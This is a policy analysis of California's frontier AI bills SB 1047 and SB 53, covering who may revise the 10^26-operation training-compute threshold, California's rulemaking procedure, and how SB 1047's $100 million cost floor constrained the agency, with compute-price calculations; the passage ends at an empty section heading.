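# Who may change California's definition of a frontier AI model: agency rules under SB 1047, advice to the legislature under SB 53

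## The two bills and why their definitions go out of date

California has written two bills to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both relied on the same threshold to define these models, 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Developers whose models exceed it take on legal duties. AI changes quickly, so any such threshold will eventually cover the wrong models, and someone must be able to change it. The two bills gave that job to different bodies.

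The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047, would have required California's Government Operations Agency to reset the number in its definition every year by regulation. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is now law. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology, which is part of the same agency, studies the definition each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which alone can put them into effect.

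### What 10^26 operations measures

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by repeatedly running data through the model, which takes arithmetic. "Training compute" is the total amount of that arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

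*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. One such chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand of them working together would need about a year, and longer in practice, because chips run below their rated speed in real training runs.

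The 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations, but official and legal summaries sometimes describe it as a rate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, described the threshold in SB 1047 as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". The mistake is easy to make because "FLOPS", with a capital S, often means operations per second, yet *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) clearly uses it for a total. The bills' own phrase, a "quantity of computing power", does not make the distinction clear either.

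SB 1047 used both kinds of measure, total operations and operations per second, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The bill set rules for operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as those capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete 10^26 operations. A machine that did the same work in one second would have to be a million times faster.

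SB 53's total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main run. They wrote that the research linking compute to performance is based on that run alone. They added that fine-tuning usually increases the compute by only about 1 percent, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. They also acknowledged that such later work can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their argument for excluding it holds only while it uses little compute compared with the main run, and SB 53's definition doesn't rely on that assumption.

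### Why legislators count operations

Legislators worry about models that could, for example, carry out a cyberattack unsupervised or help someone build a biological weapon. Compute is a stand-in for such capabilities. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. But compute is only correlated with capability, and its correlation with danger is looser. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

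Training compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. The alternatives, a model's abilities and its effect on the public, are harder to determine and can only be measured later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, points out that nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or measure its effect on the public until people are using it. This mattered a good deal for SB 1047 because some of its duties began before training. A developer cannot comply at that stage with a rule whose scope depends on tests of the finished model.

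The compute threshold had a precedent in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes a serious risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute, and would use compute only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against using compute alone. Both California bills added a financial test to the compute threshold. SB 1047 required that the training compute cost more than $100 million, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

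### What a covered developer must do

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. It would also have required a yearly outside audit and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

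SB 53 requires less, mostly disclosure. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

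These duties all begin at a single compute threshold. A developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has none of them under SB 53, which only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their models below the threshold. As with any threshold, the duties start abruptly even though risk rises gradually. Whoever sets the number therefore decides which companies have any of these duties.

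### Changing a rule and advising on one

A statute is a law that the legislature passes and the governor signs. Changing a number in it requires passing another bill. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority that a statute gives it. Within that authority, a regulation binds companies just as a statute does, but the agency can amend it without a vote of the legislature. SB 1047 wrote the initial numbers into the statute and left later ones to regulation.

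The two bills are easy to confuse because their provisions for updating the definition are so similar. Both set a first deadline of 1 January 2027 and require a review every year after that. Both call for a definition that keeps up with the technology, the scientific literature and accepted standards. But under SB 1047 the agency "shall issue regulations", while under SB 53 the department "shall make recommendations". If the department recommends a new threshold and the legislature does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26.

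Lawyers' summaries can be unclear about who may update the definition. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says that SB 53 requires the department "to update the law", then mentions recommendations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* correctly states that the legislature must adopt any update.

The main dates are these:

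- August 2024: the legislature passes SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes it and asks three academic leaders for a report on how to govern frontier AI.
- 17 June 2025: their working group publishes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, a date that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gave companies in advance.
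- 1 June 2026: public input closes for the first review, under the terms in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.
- 1 January 2027: the department's first recommendations fall due.

The question of scope is still open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation, including which companies should be subject to such policies. It also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

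### How a fixed number ages

A compute threshold can cover models that no longer matter, so that developers file reports nobody needs and officials spend time reading them. It can also miss capable models that were trained with less compute, in which case the state may learn of a danger only after the harm. Heim and Koessler call such thresholds overinclusive and underinclusive. An old threshold can be both at once, because unremarkable models exceed it as developers spend more on compute, while more efficient training methods allow developers to build dangerous models that fall below it.

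Which models "no longer matter" depends on the law's purpose, which differs between the two bills. SB 1047 directed the agency to aim at models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, while SB 53 directs the department to aim at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Suppose a model could help a novice make a weapon when it was released, and newer models are now far more capable. The older model can still help the novice, so it would stay in the definition under SB 1047's aim for as long as that risk is significant, but there is a case for dropping it under SB 53's. In one of the findings at the head of SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

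Better algorithms are the most familiar reason that thresholds go out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so increasingly powerful models fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower the threshold, but they also give reasons to raise it. As computing gets cheaper, less wealthy developers can reach any given threshold, so the burden falls on companies less able to carry it. Experience may also show that models at a certain level are fairly harmless. Nobody can schedule the changes in advance, because the threshold may need to go either up or down.

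Researchers disagree about how much this damages the whole approach. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that the link between compute and risk may weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler answer that Hooker overlooks the modest function of a threshold, which is to pick out models for scrutiny. That is a fair reply to the charge that thresholds are crude, but it is less convincing on obsolescence, because a threshold that misses dangerous models fails even at that modest function.

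Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is a harder case. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability but takes far fewer operations to train. If the law counts only those operations, the small model may fall below the threshold. SB 53's counting rule covers changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, but does not mention learning from another model's outputs. A recital to the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering distillation because it counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

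Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when it is used. A model that reasons longer before it answers, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, can do things that would otherwise have taken a bigger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that every threshold regime it surveys attaches duties to training compute and none attaches them to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) offers a rough repair, which is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. The combined measure would track ability better but lose some of the early certainty that made compute attractive, because a developer can estimate training compute in advance, whereas inference compute depends partly on what customers later do with the model.

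Lowering the compute threshold can make up for better algorithms, at least for a while. But it can catch distilled models only by also covering a great many harmless models of the same size, and no threshold based on training compute, however low, accounts for what happens when a model is used. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended that policymakers have ways to replace the metric as well as revise its value.

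## What SB 1047 would have let a state agency change

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change two thresholds in the definition of a "covered model", the bill's term for a model subject to its rules. The first was the amount of computation in an original training run that made a model covered, initially 10^26 operations. The second was the amount of computation used in fine-tuning that turned an existing covered model into a new one, initially 3 × 10^25 operations. Only the legislature could have changed the rest of the definition.

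The power came from two sections of the enrolled version (the final text that both houses passed) of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Section 22602(e) defined a covered model. Section 11547.6(d) set out when the Government Operations Agency was to revise that definition and what it was to consider.

### The two thresholds

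Section 22602(e) contained two definitions, one for the period before 1 January 2027 and one from that date. Under both, a model could qualify through its original training or through fine-tuning, and either way it had to meet a compute condition and a cost condition. The later definition kept the dollar amounts but left the agency to set the compute figures.

| Condition | Before 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
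|---|---|---|
| Compute for original training | More than 10^26 operations | The agency's number |
| Cost of that compute | More than $100 million | More than $100 million |
| Compute for fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The agency's number |
| Cost of that compute | More than $10 million | More than $10 million |

Developers would have had to make their own reasonable estimates of the costs, using average cloud prices at the start of the work. From 2026, an inflation clause would have adjusted the cost conditions automatically in line with California's consumer price index, leaving officials no discretion over the adjustment.

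The threshold for original training determined which newly built models the law covered, while the fine-tuning threshold mostly determined who was responsible for a model after someone other than its developer had altered it. A company that fine-tuned a covered model past that threshold became the developer of a new covered model, with duties of its own. Below the threshold, the altered copy was a "covered model derivative", and several of the original developer's duties extended to it. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would therefore have shifted responsibility from the companies that build models to the companies that adapt them.

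### What the agency could not change

The agency could not have replaced compute with a different kind of measure, such as a test of dangerous abilities, or counted the computation a model performs in use, however strong the evidence for doing so. Section 22602(e) defined covered models by "a quantity of computing power" both before and after 2027, and section 11547.6 required every updated definition to contain both compute thresholds. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues recommended providing a way to replace the metric, which the bill did not do.

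The agency also could not have changed the dollar amounts, and the $100 million condition would have limited the effect of lowering the compute threshold. The bill fixed the definition of critical harm and the figure of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters as well.

SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Its definition of a derivative, in section 22602(f), set the same condition for fine-tuned copies. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative. A court might have read the bill differently, but the agency could not have closed the gap by regulation.

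Section 22602(e) also had no exemption for models that already existed when a threshold changed. Suppose the agency had lowered the threshold for original training to 5 × 10^25 operations. A model trained a year earlier with 7 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $120 million, would have met the new definition. Its developer could not have carried out the pre-training duties retroactively, but other duties lasted as long as a covered model was in commercial or public use, such as the yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General in AGORA's copy of the bill. The definition did not specify how these continuing duties would apply to a model that became covered only later.

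Section 11547.6 would also have required the agency each year to issue binding regulations for the outside audits and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Both would have had to be consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The bill put no such condition on the compute thresholds.

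### How the agency had to choose the numbers

The bill required the agency to "update" both thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but did not make clear whether readopting the same numbers would count. An agency that still thought 10^26 was right would presumably have readopted it.

Section 11547.6(d) required the updated definition to keep up with technology, science, and national and international standards, and to apply to models that "pose significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable severity also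 counted, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The agency then had to take three things into account:

- the compute used to train covered models that had been "identified as being reasonably likely" to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

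The first of these factors concerned only covered models, which by definition were already above the thresholds. A dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have fallen outside this factor, even though it would have been the best evidence for lowering the compute threshold. The agency could still have relied on such a model under the general instruction to follow technological developments and the scientific literature.

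The federal factor would have mattered less than the drafters expected, because the executive order that used the 10^26 threshold is no longer in force. The agency might have considered the European Union's threshold of 10^25 as an international standard.

The power to update the definition originated in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the agency's discretion as "considerably constrained", pointing to the required aims and to the cost condition that only the legislature could change. That description is accurate in that the agency could change only two numbers in the definition, but less accurate about how far it could move them. The agency had to consider certain factors, but none of them dictated a result, and the bill had no formula, no ranking of the factors and no limit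 on the size of a yearly change.

### The Board of Frontier Models

Under section 11547.6(g), a new body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have had to approve all regulations and guidance the agency adopted under section 11547.6, including any new threshold. The board was to have nine members from 1 January 2026, a year before the first regulations were due.

The governor would have appointed five of them, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. One would have come from the open-source community and another from an AI company or elsewhere in the industry. The other three would have been specialists: one in AI safety, one in defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and one in weapons of mass destruction.

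The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have filled the last two seats, and the bill did not require any particular background for them.

Members could not have held a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board" when appointed or during their term. This would have made the industry seat harder to fill, because an employee who held shares in a company that trained covered models could not have taken it. The likely candidates would have been people from smaller AI companies, or people who had left a large one and sold their shares. Members would also have had to be free of outside influence, take no instructions from anyone and avoid any occupation incompatible with their duties.

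Those rules would have protected the board from companies better than from politicians. Each member would have served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The governor would have appointed five members, a majority, and could have dismissed any of them. The governor could also have chosen the board's executive officer, again with Senate confirmation, and removed that person at will.

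The board would have been part of the Government Operations Agency but independent of the Department of Technology, which now advises on the definition under SB 53. Section 11547.6 would have let the board approve regulations but not write them. If the agency had proposed a threshold of 10^27 and the board wanted 3 × 10^26, the board could have rejected the proposal and waited for another.

### How California adopts a regulation

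The agency would have had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how state agencies make regulations, because Section 11547.6 neither exempted the thresholds from the Act's ordinary procedure nor declared them emergency regulations.

Under that law, an agency first publishes a notice of its proposal, the proposed text and its reasons. The public then has at least 45 days to comment, and anyone interested can ask for a hearing. If the agency makes substantial changes that are still closely related to the original proposal, it must allow at least 15 more days for comment. The agency must also respond in writing to objections and recommendations.

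The agency then sends the regulation and the full record to the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations before they become law. The office has 30 working days to check, among other things, that the agency had legal authority, that the record shows a need for the regulation and that the people affected can understand it. It could have rejected a threshold that the agency had failed to justify, but it could not have chosen a different one, because it does not substitute its own view of the best policy.

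The comment period and the legal review add up to about three months. Drafting the proposal, answering comments and making revisions take longer, and a contested regulation can easily take most of a year. An agency that has not submitted its regulation within a year of the notice must start again.

Approved regulations normally take effect on the first day of a quarter. For a regulation to take effect on 1 January, the Office of Administrative Law must file it with the Secretary of State by 30 November. To meet that deadline, the Government Operations Agency would have needed to publish its first proposal by about the end of August 2026, assuming that it made no revisions and that the office used all the time it was allowed. The Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve the regulation, but the bill did not specify at what stage.

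If each regulation took nine months, an agency required to issue one every year would have had three months to study the effects of one threshold before proposing the next. California has a faster procedure for emergencies, in which the office decides within ten days, but emergency regulations normally expire after 180 days unless the agency extends them or completes the ordinary process. To use this procedure, the agency would have had to show that serious harm required immediate action. Evidence of a newly discovered danger might have met that test, but a threshold gradually becoming outdated probably would not have.

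### What happened if the agency was late

Under SB 1047, if the agency had not adopted a regulation covering both thresholds before 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted one. A parallel clause would have preserved the fine-tuning figure in the definition of a derivative.

This default would have kept the existing thresholds in place if the agency's regulation was late. Without it, the definition for 2027 onwards would have referred to numbers that did not exist, and developers could have argued that the law covered no models. Nobody could have escaped the law by delaying the rulemaking, although a company that expected a lower threshold would still have gained from delay. Section 11547.6 set no penalty for the agency if it was late.

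The default applied only to the first regulation. If the agency had set a threshold in 2027 and then failed to act in 2028, the 2027 threshold would have remained in effect. The bill had no clause that restored 10^26, and regulations generally stay in effect until an agency amends or repeals them.

The original definition lasted until the agency "adopted" a regulation, but an adopted regulation could not take effect until the board had approved it. If the agency had adopted a new threshold in December and the board had approved it in March, then on a literal reading neither the old threshold nor the new one would have applied in the months between. A court would probably have kept the old threshold in force, since the clause existed to prevent such a gap.

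### How the power developed in the 2024 drafts

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, the bill gave no agency the power to update the definition by regulation. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then called, would have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology to issue guidance and review developers' certifications. The division would have had no authority over which models the law covered.

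The early definition needed less updating because part of it adjusted automatically. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmark tests. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described the same two-part test. A later wording based the comparison on the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. If better methods had allowed a developer to match that performance with 3 × 10^25 operations two years later, the new model would have been covered without any official action. The drawback was that developers had to predict before training how well a model would score, so they could not be certain whether it would be covered.

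The Assembly's amendments of 5 June removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost condition. In that version, the definition changed over time only through the inflation adjustment to the dollar amount. The division still had to publish guidance by July 2026 on how to tell whether a model was covered, but that guidance could not alter the thresholds. The claim that SB 1047 updated its definition only for inflation is true of this draft but not of the enrolled bill, whose official summary lists the yearly regulations.

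The privacy committee proposed the update power two weeks later, at its 18 June hearing. It thought the threshold might need to be lowered or raised. The most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill, and the committee thought it unlikely but possible that one of them could cause a critical harm. It also worried that, once there were models a thousand times larger than the threshold, covering harmless models would overwhelm the regulator.

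The committee saw "a more serious issue" with fine-tuning. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The bill left the original developer responsible for altered copies until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety for all fine-tuning below that threshold. The comparison gave good reason to doubt the bill's threshold, but it did not establish the right one, because a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous.

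The committee's amendments gave the power to the Frontier Model Division, moved the division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, and created a five-member board to supervise it. The committee explained that the division would now decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, and that a board with varied perspectives would help keep its work "fair and free of bias". That July, the law firm Orrick (2024) warned businesses that the yearly revisions could bring more of them under the law.

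The 3 July version of SB 1047 required the division to aim its thresholds at models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harms. The enrolled bill changed this to "significant risk". The July wording would have left more room to drop an older model once riskier ones appeared.

Wiener's August amendments removed the division. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributes this to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". The division's three most important tasks, including the compute thresholds, went to the existing Government Operations Agency. The board grew from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The California Legislature's text of 22 August already included the new arrangement and the default for a missed deadline.

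The board would have directly supervised the office that wrote the regulations under the July version of the bill, but under the final version it would have approved or rejected the work of an agency it did not run. The July version also let the division charge developers fees to cover its costs. Section 11547.6 of the enrolled bill had no such provision, so the yearly rulemaking would have needed money from elsewhere in the state budget.

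The August amendments also added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning, to protect people who adapt open-source models. Calvin stressed that no government agency could change it. If training a model with 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $10 million would buy about 10^25 operations at the same price. The agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to about 10^25, but lowering it further would have had no effect, because fine-tuning with fewer operations would have cost less than $10 million. The committee's strongest evidence for an update power had concerned fine-tuning on a far smaller scale. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens would cost less than two dollars at that price, so after August the agency could not have made anyone a developer for doing it, whatever threshold it chose.

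## How the fixed $100 million floor limited the agency's power

SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. The Government Operations Agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor. It therefore could not extend the law to models that cost less than that to train, however low it set the compute threshold.

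### The effective threshold

The tests use different units, but the price of compute converts one into the other. Let T be the compute threshold, F the cost floor in dollars, and e the number of operations that one dollar buys. Training with C operations costs C/e dollars. The law covers the model if C is greater than T and C/e is greater than F. The second condition is the same as C being greater than F × e, so C has to exceed both numbers:

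effective threshold = the larger of T and F × e

For example, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, or 7.2 × 10^17 per dollar. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25.

With T at its original 10^26, the floor has no effect in this example because every model above the threshold costs more than $100 million. If the agency halves T to 5 × 10^25, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations passes the compute test but stays outside the law because it costs only about $83 million. The change adds only models trained with more than 7.2 × 10^25 operations, the point at which training costs about $100 million. Lowering T further, even to 10^24, would add no more models.

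The floor did not limit how far the agency could raise the threshold. If the agency had set T at 10^27, the effective threshold would have been 10^27, and developers could have spent almost $1.4 billion training a model without coming under the law. The floor therefore protected developers if the agency wanted to cover too much, but it did not protect the public if the agency wanted to cover too little.

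### When the price of compute changes

Suppose the price of compute halves, so that the same chip rents for $1 an hour. Then $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and the effective threshold rises to that number even though T is still 10^26. A developer that spent $167 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at the old price has to comply, but a competitor that trains an identical model for $83 million at the new price does not.

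This change happens without anyone deciding on it, and the agency cannot undo it by lowering T, which is already the smaller of the two numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw the problem when it proposed the update power. It expected that the legislature might have to change the floor if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm. SB 1047 therefore relied on the legislature to update the cost half of its definition, as SB 53 now does for the whole definition.

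Opponents also objected to this unequal treatment. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that one company would face regulation "in perpetuity" while a competitor could train a model six months later and face none. The letter addressed an earlier draft, but the enrolled bill kept this disparity.

If prices rise instead, $100 million buys fewer operations: 3.6 × 10^25 at $4 an hour. With T at 10^26, the law covers the same models as before, but the agency can now extend coverage further by lowering T, down to 3.6 × 10^25. If it has already lowered T to 5 × 10^25, the price increase widens coverage automatically, because the effective threshold falls from 7.2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for models whose training starts at the new price.

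### What $100 million buys in 2026

In 2024, people following the bill mostly expected compute prices to fall. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* repeated a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. That August, in *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the cost would be below $100 million by January 2027. The agency would then have been able to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it.

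Rental prices in autumn 2026 make that forecast look doubtful. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100, an NVIDIA chip introduced in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and for a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a late-November implied price of $9.52 an hour for the newer B200.

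The table below shows the formula's results at these prices if training runs at about 40 percent of each chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and the B200 performs 9 × 10^14.

| Chip and hourly price | Operations per dollar | Cost of 10^26 operations | $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative chip, $2.00 | 7.2 × 10^17 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
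| H100, transactions, $2.74 | 5.3 × 10^17 | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| H100, advertised, $3.53 | 4.1 × 10^17 | $245 million | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| B200, implied, $9.52 | 3.4 × 10^17 | $294 million | 3.4 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, an agency making its first update for January 2027 could have lowered the compute threshold by roughly half, and perhaps by two thirds, before the $100 million floor prevented further reductions.

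The result depends heavily on how a developer trains. Some developers now do much of their arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision. If a developer using 8-bit numbers kept the chip equally busy, 10^26 operations at $2.74 an hour would cost about $95 million. Mowshowitz's forecast would then be right for that developer, and the agency could not bring any more of its models under the law by lowering the threshold.

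### Fine-tuning

The same formula applies to fine-tuning, with a floor of $10 million and an initial threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At the illustrative price, that many operations cost about $42 million, while $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24. The agency could therefore have cut the fine-tuning threshold to about a quarter of its initial value before reaching the floor, but the threshold for original training only to about 72 percent.

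Whatever the price of compute, the agency had three times as much room, in proportion, to lower the fine-tuning threshold as the threshold for original training, because the fine-tuning threshold was 30 percent as high but its cost floor was only 10 percent as high. At the H100 transaction price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $57 million. Mowshowitz had presumed that they would cost less than $10 million by 2027, which on the same assumptions would require an H100 price below 50 cents an hour.

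The $100 million floor for original training also limited what the agency could do about fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning part of the definition applied only to models made from a covered model. If a model had cost $60 million to train, and so was not covered, a second company could have spent $50 million fine-tuning it without becoming a developer on that basis, whatever fine-tuning threshold the agency chose.

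### Inflation, market prices and the developer's estimate

The floor was fixed in real terms, so its dollar amount would change each year with consumer prices. With inflation at 3 percent a year, $100 million would become about $116 million after five years. At the illustrative price, that would raise the floor from 7.2 × 10^25 operations to 8.3 × 10^25.

A consumer price index tracks rent, food and other household spending, which have little to do with the price of chips. If compute had become cheaper while other prices rose, the inflation adjustment would have made coverage shrink faster. The California Legislature also wrote inflation clauses into the definitions of a covered model and of critical harm, but not into the definition of a derivative, so the $10 million threshold for derivatives would have stayed the same while the matching threshold for covered models rose.

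Developers had to use average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not count its own lower costs, and later price changes made no difference. Fixing the price at the start let a developer work out in advance whether it had to comply, but the result could depend on the starting date. The B200's implied price rose 4.7 percent in one week in November 2026, so a planned run worth $97 million before the rise would have been worth more than $101 million after it.

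The bill did not specify which market average to use. Suppose the agency had lowered T to 4 × 10^25, and a developer planned to train a model on H100s with 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The training would cost about $86 million at the October transaction price and $110 million at the advertised price, so the law would cover the model only if the advertised price were used. The bill left the assessment to the developer, as long as it was reasonable.

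Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the cost test left many costs unsettled. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) asked whether training costs included data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had built. The bill's test is based on the cost of the "quantity of computing power" used to train the model, which rules out salaries and purchases of data. It is less clear whether failed or repeated runs count, or the developer's own later fine-tuning. Mowshowitz read the fine-tuning as counting towards the $100 million.

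The coalition letter predicted that the regulator would have to investigate companies' finances to find out which ones exceeded the $100 million floor. The August amendments removed the division the letter was referring to, but they did not solve this problem. A developer that calculated its own costs at $98 million would not have owed the state a statement of compliance, so the Attorney General would have had no routine way to see the calculation.

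### A capable model that cost little to train

A capable model could cost far less to train than the $100 million floor. In December 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek described performance comparable to that of leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

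That figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and because it uses an assumed rental price for chips, it does not reflect what the company spent on buying them. The figure far understates the cost of building a company that can produce such a model.

Yet it is close to the cost as SB 1047 defined it, which was the rental price of the compute used to train the model in question. On the most natural reading, that excluded payroll and experiments that trained other models. The $2 rent might have been below the market average, but it would have had to be about $36 an hour for the same run to cost $100 million.

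Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold enough to include the model, to about a thirtieth of its initial value, the $100 million floor would have kept it out.

The agency could not have regulated DeepSeek-V3 even with good evidence that the model could cause a critical harm. There is no such evidence, and an agency with full discretion might well have left the model alone.

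The floor also undercut the committee's own reason for the update power. The committee thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of a critical harm, so the threshold might need to come down. At the illustrative price, training that model cost about $14 million. The committee warned that the floor could become an obstacle if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap, but the model in its own example already cost far less than $100 million, so the agency could not have used its new power to cover it.

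### Why the sponsors wanted the floor

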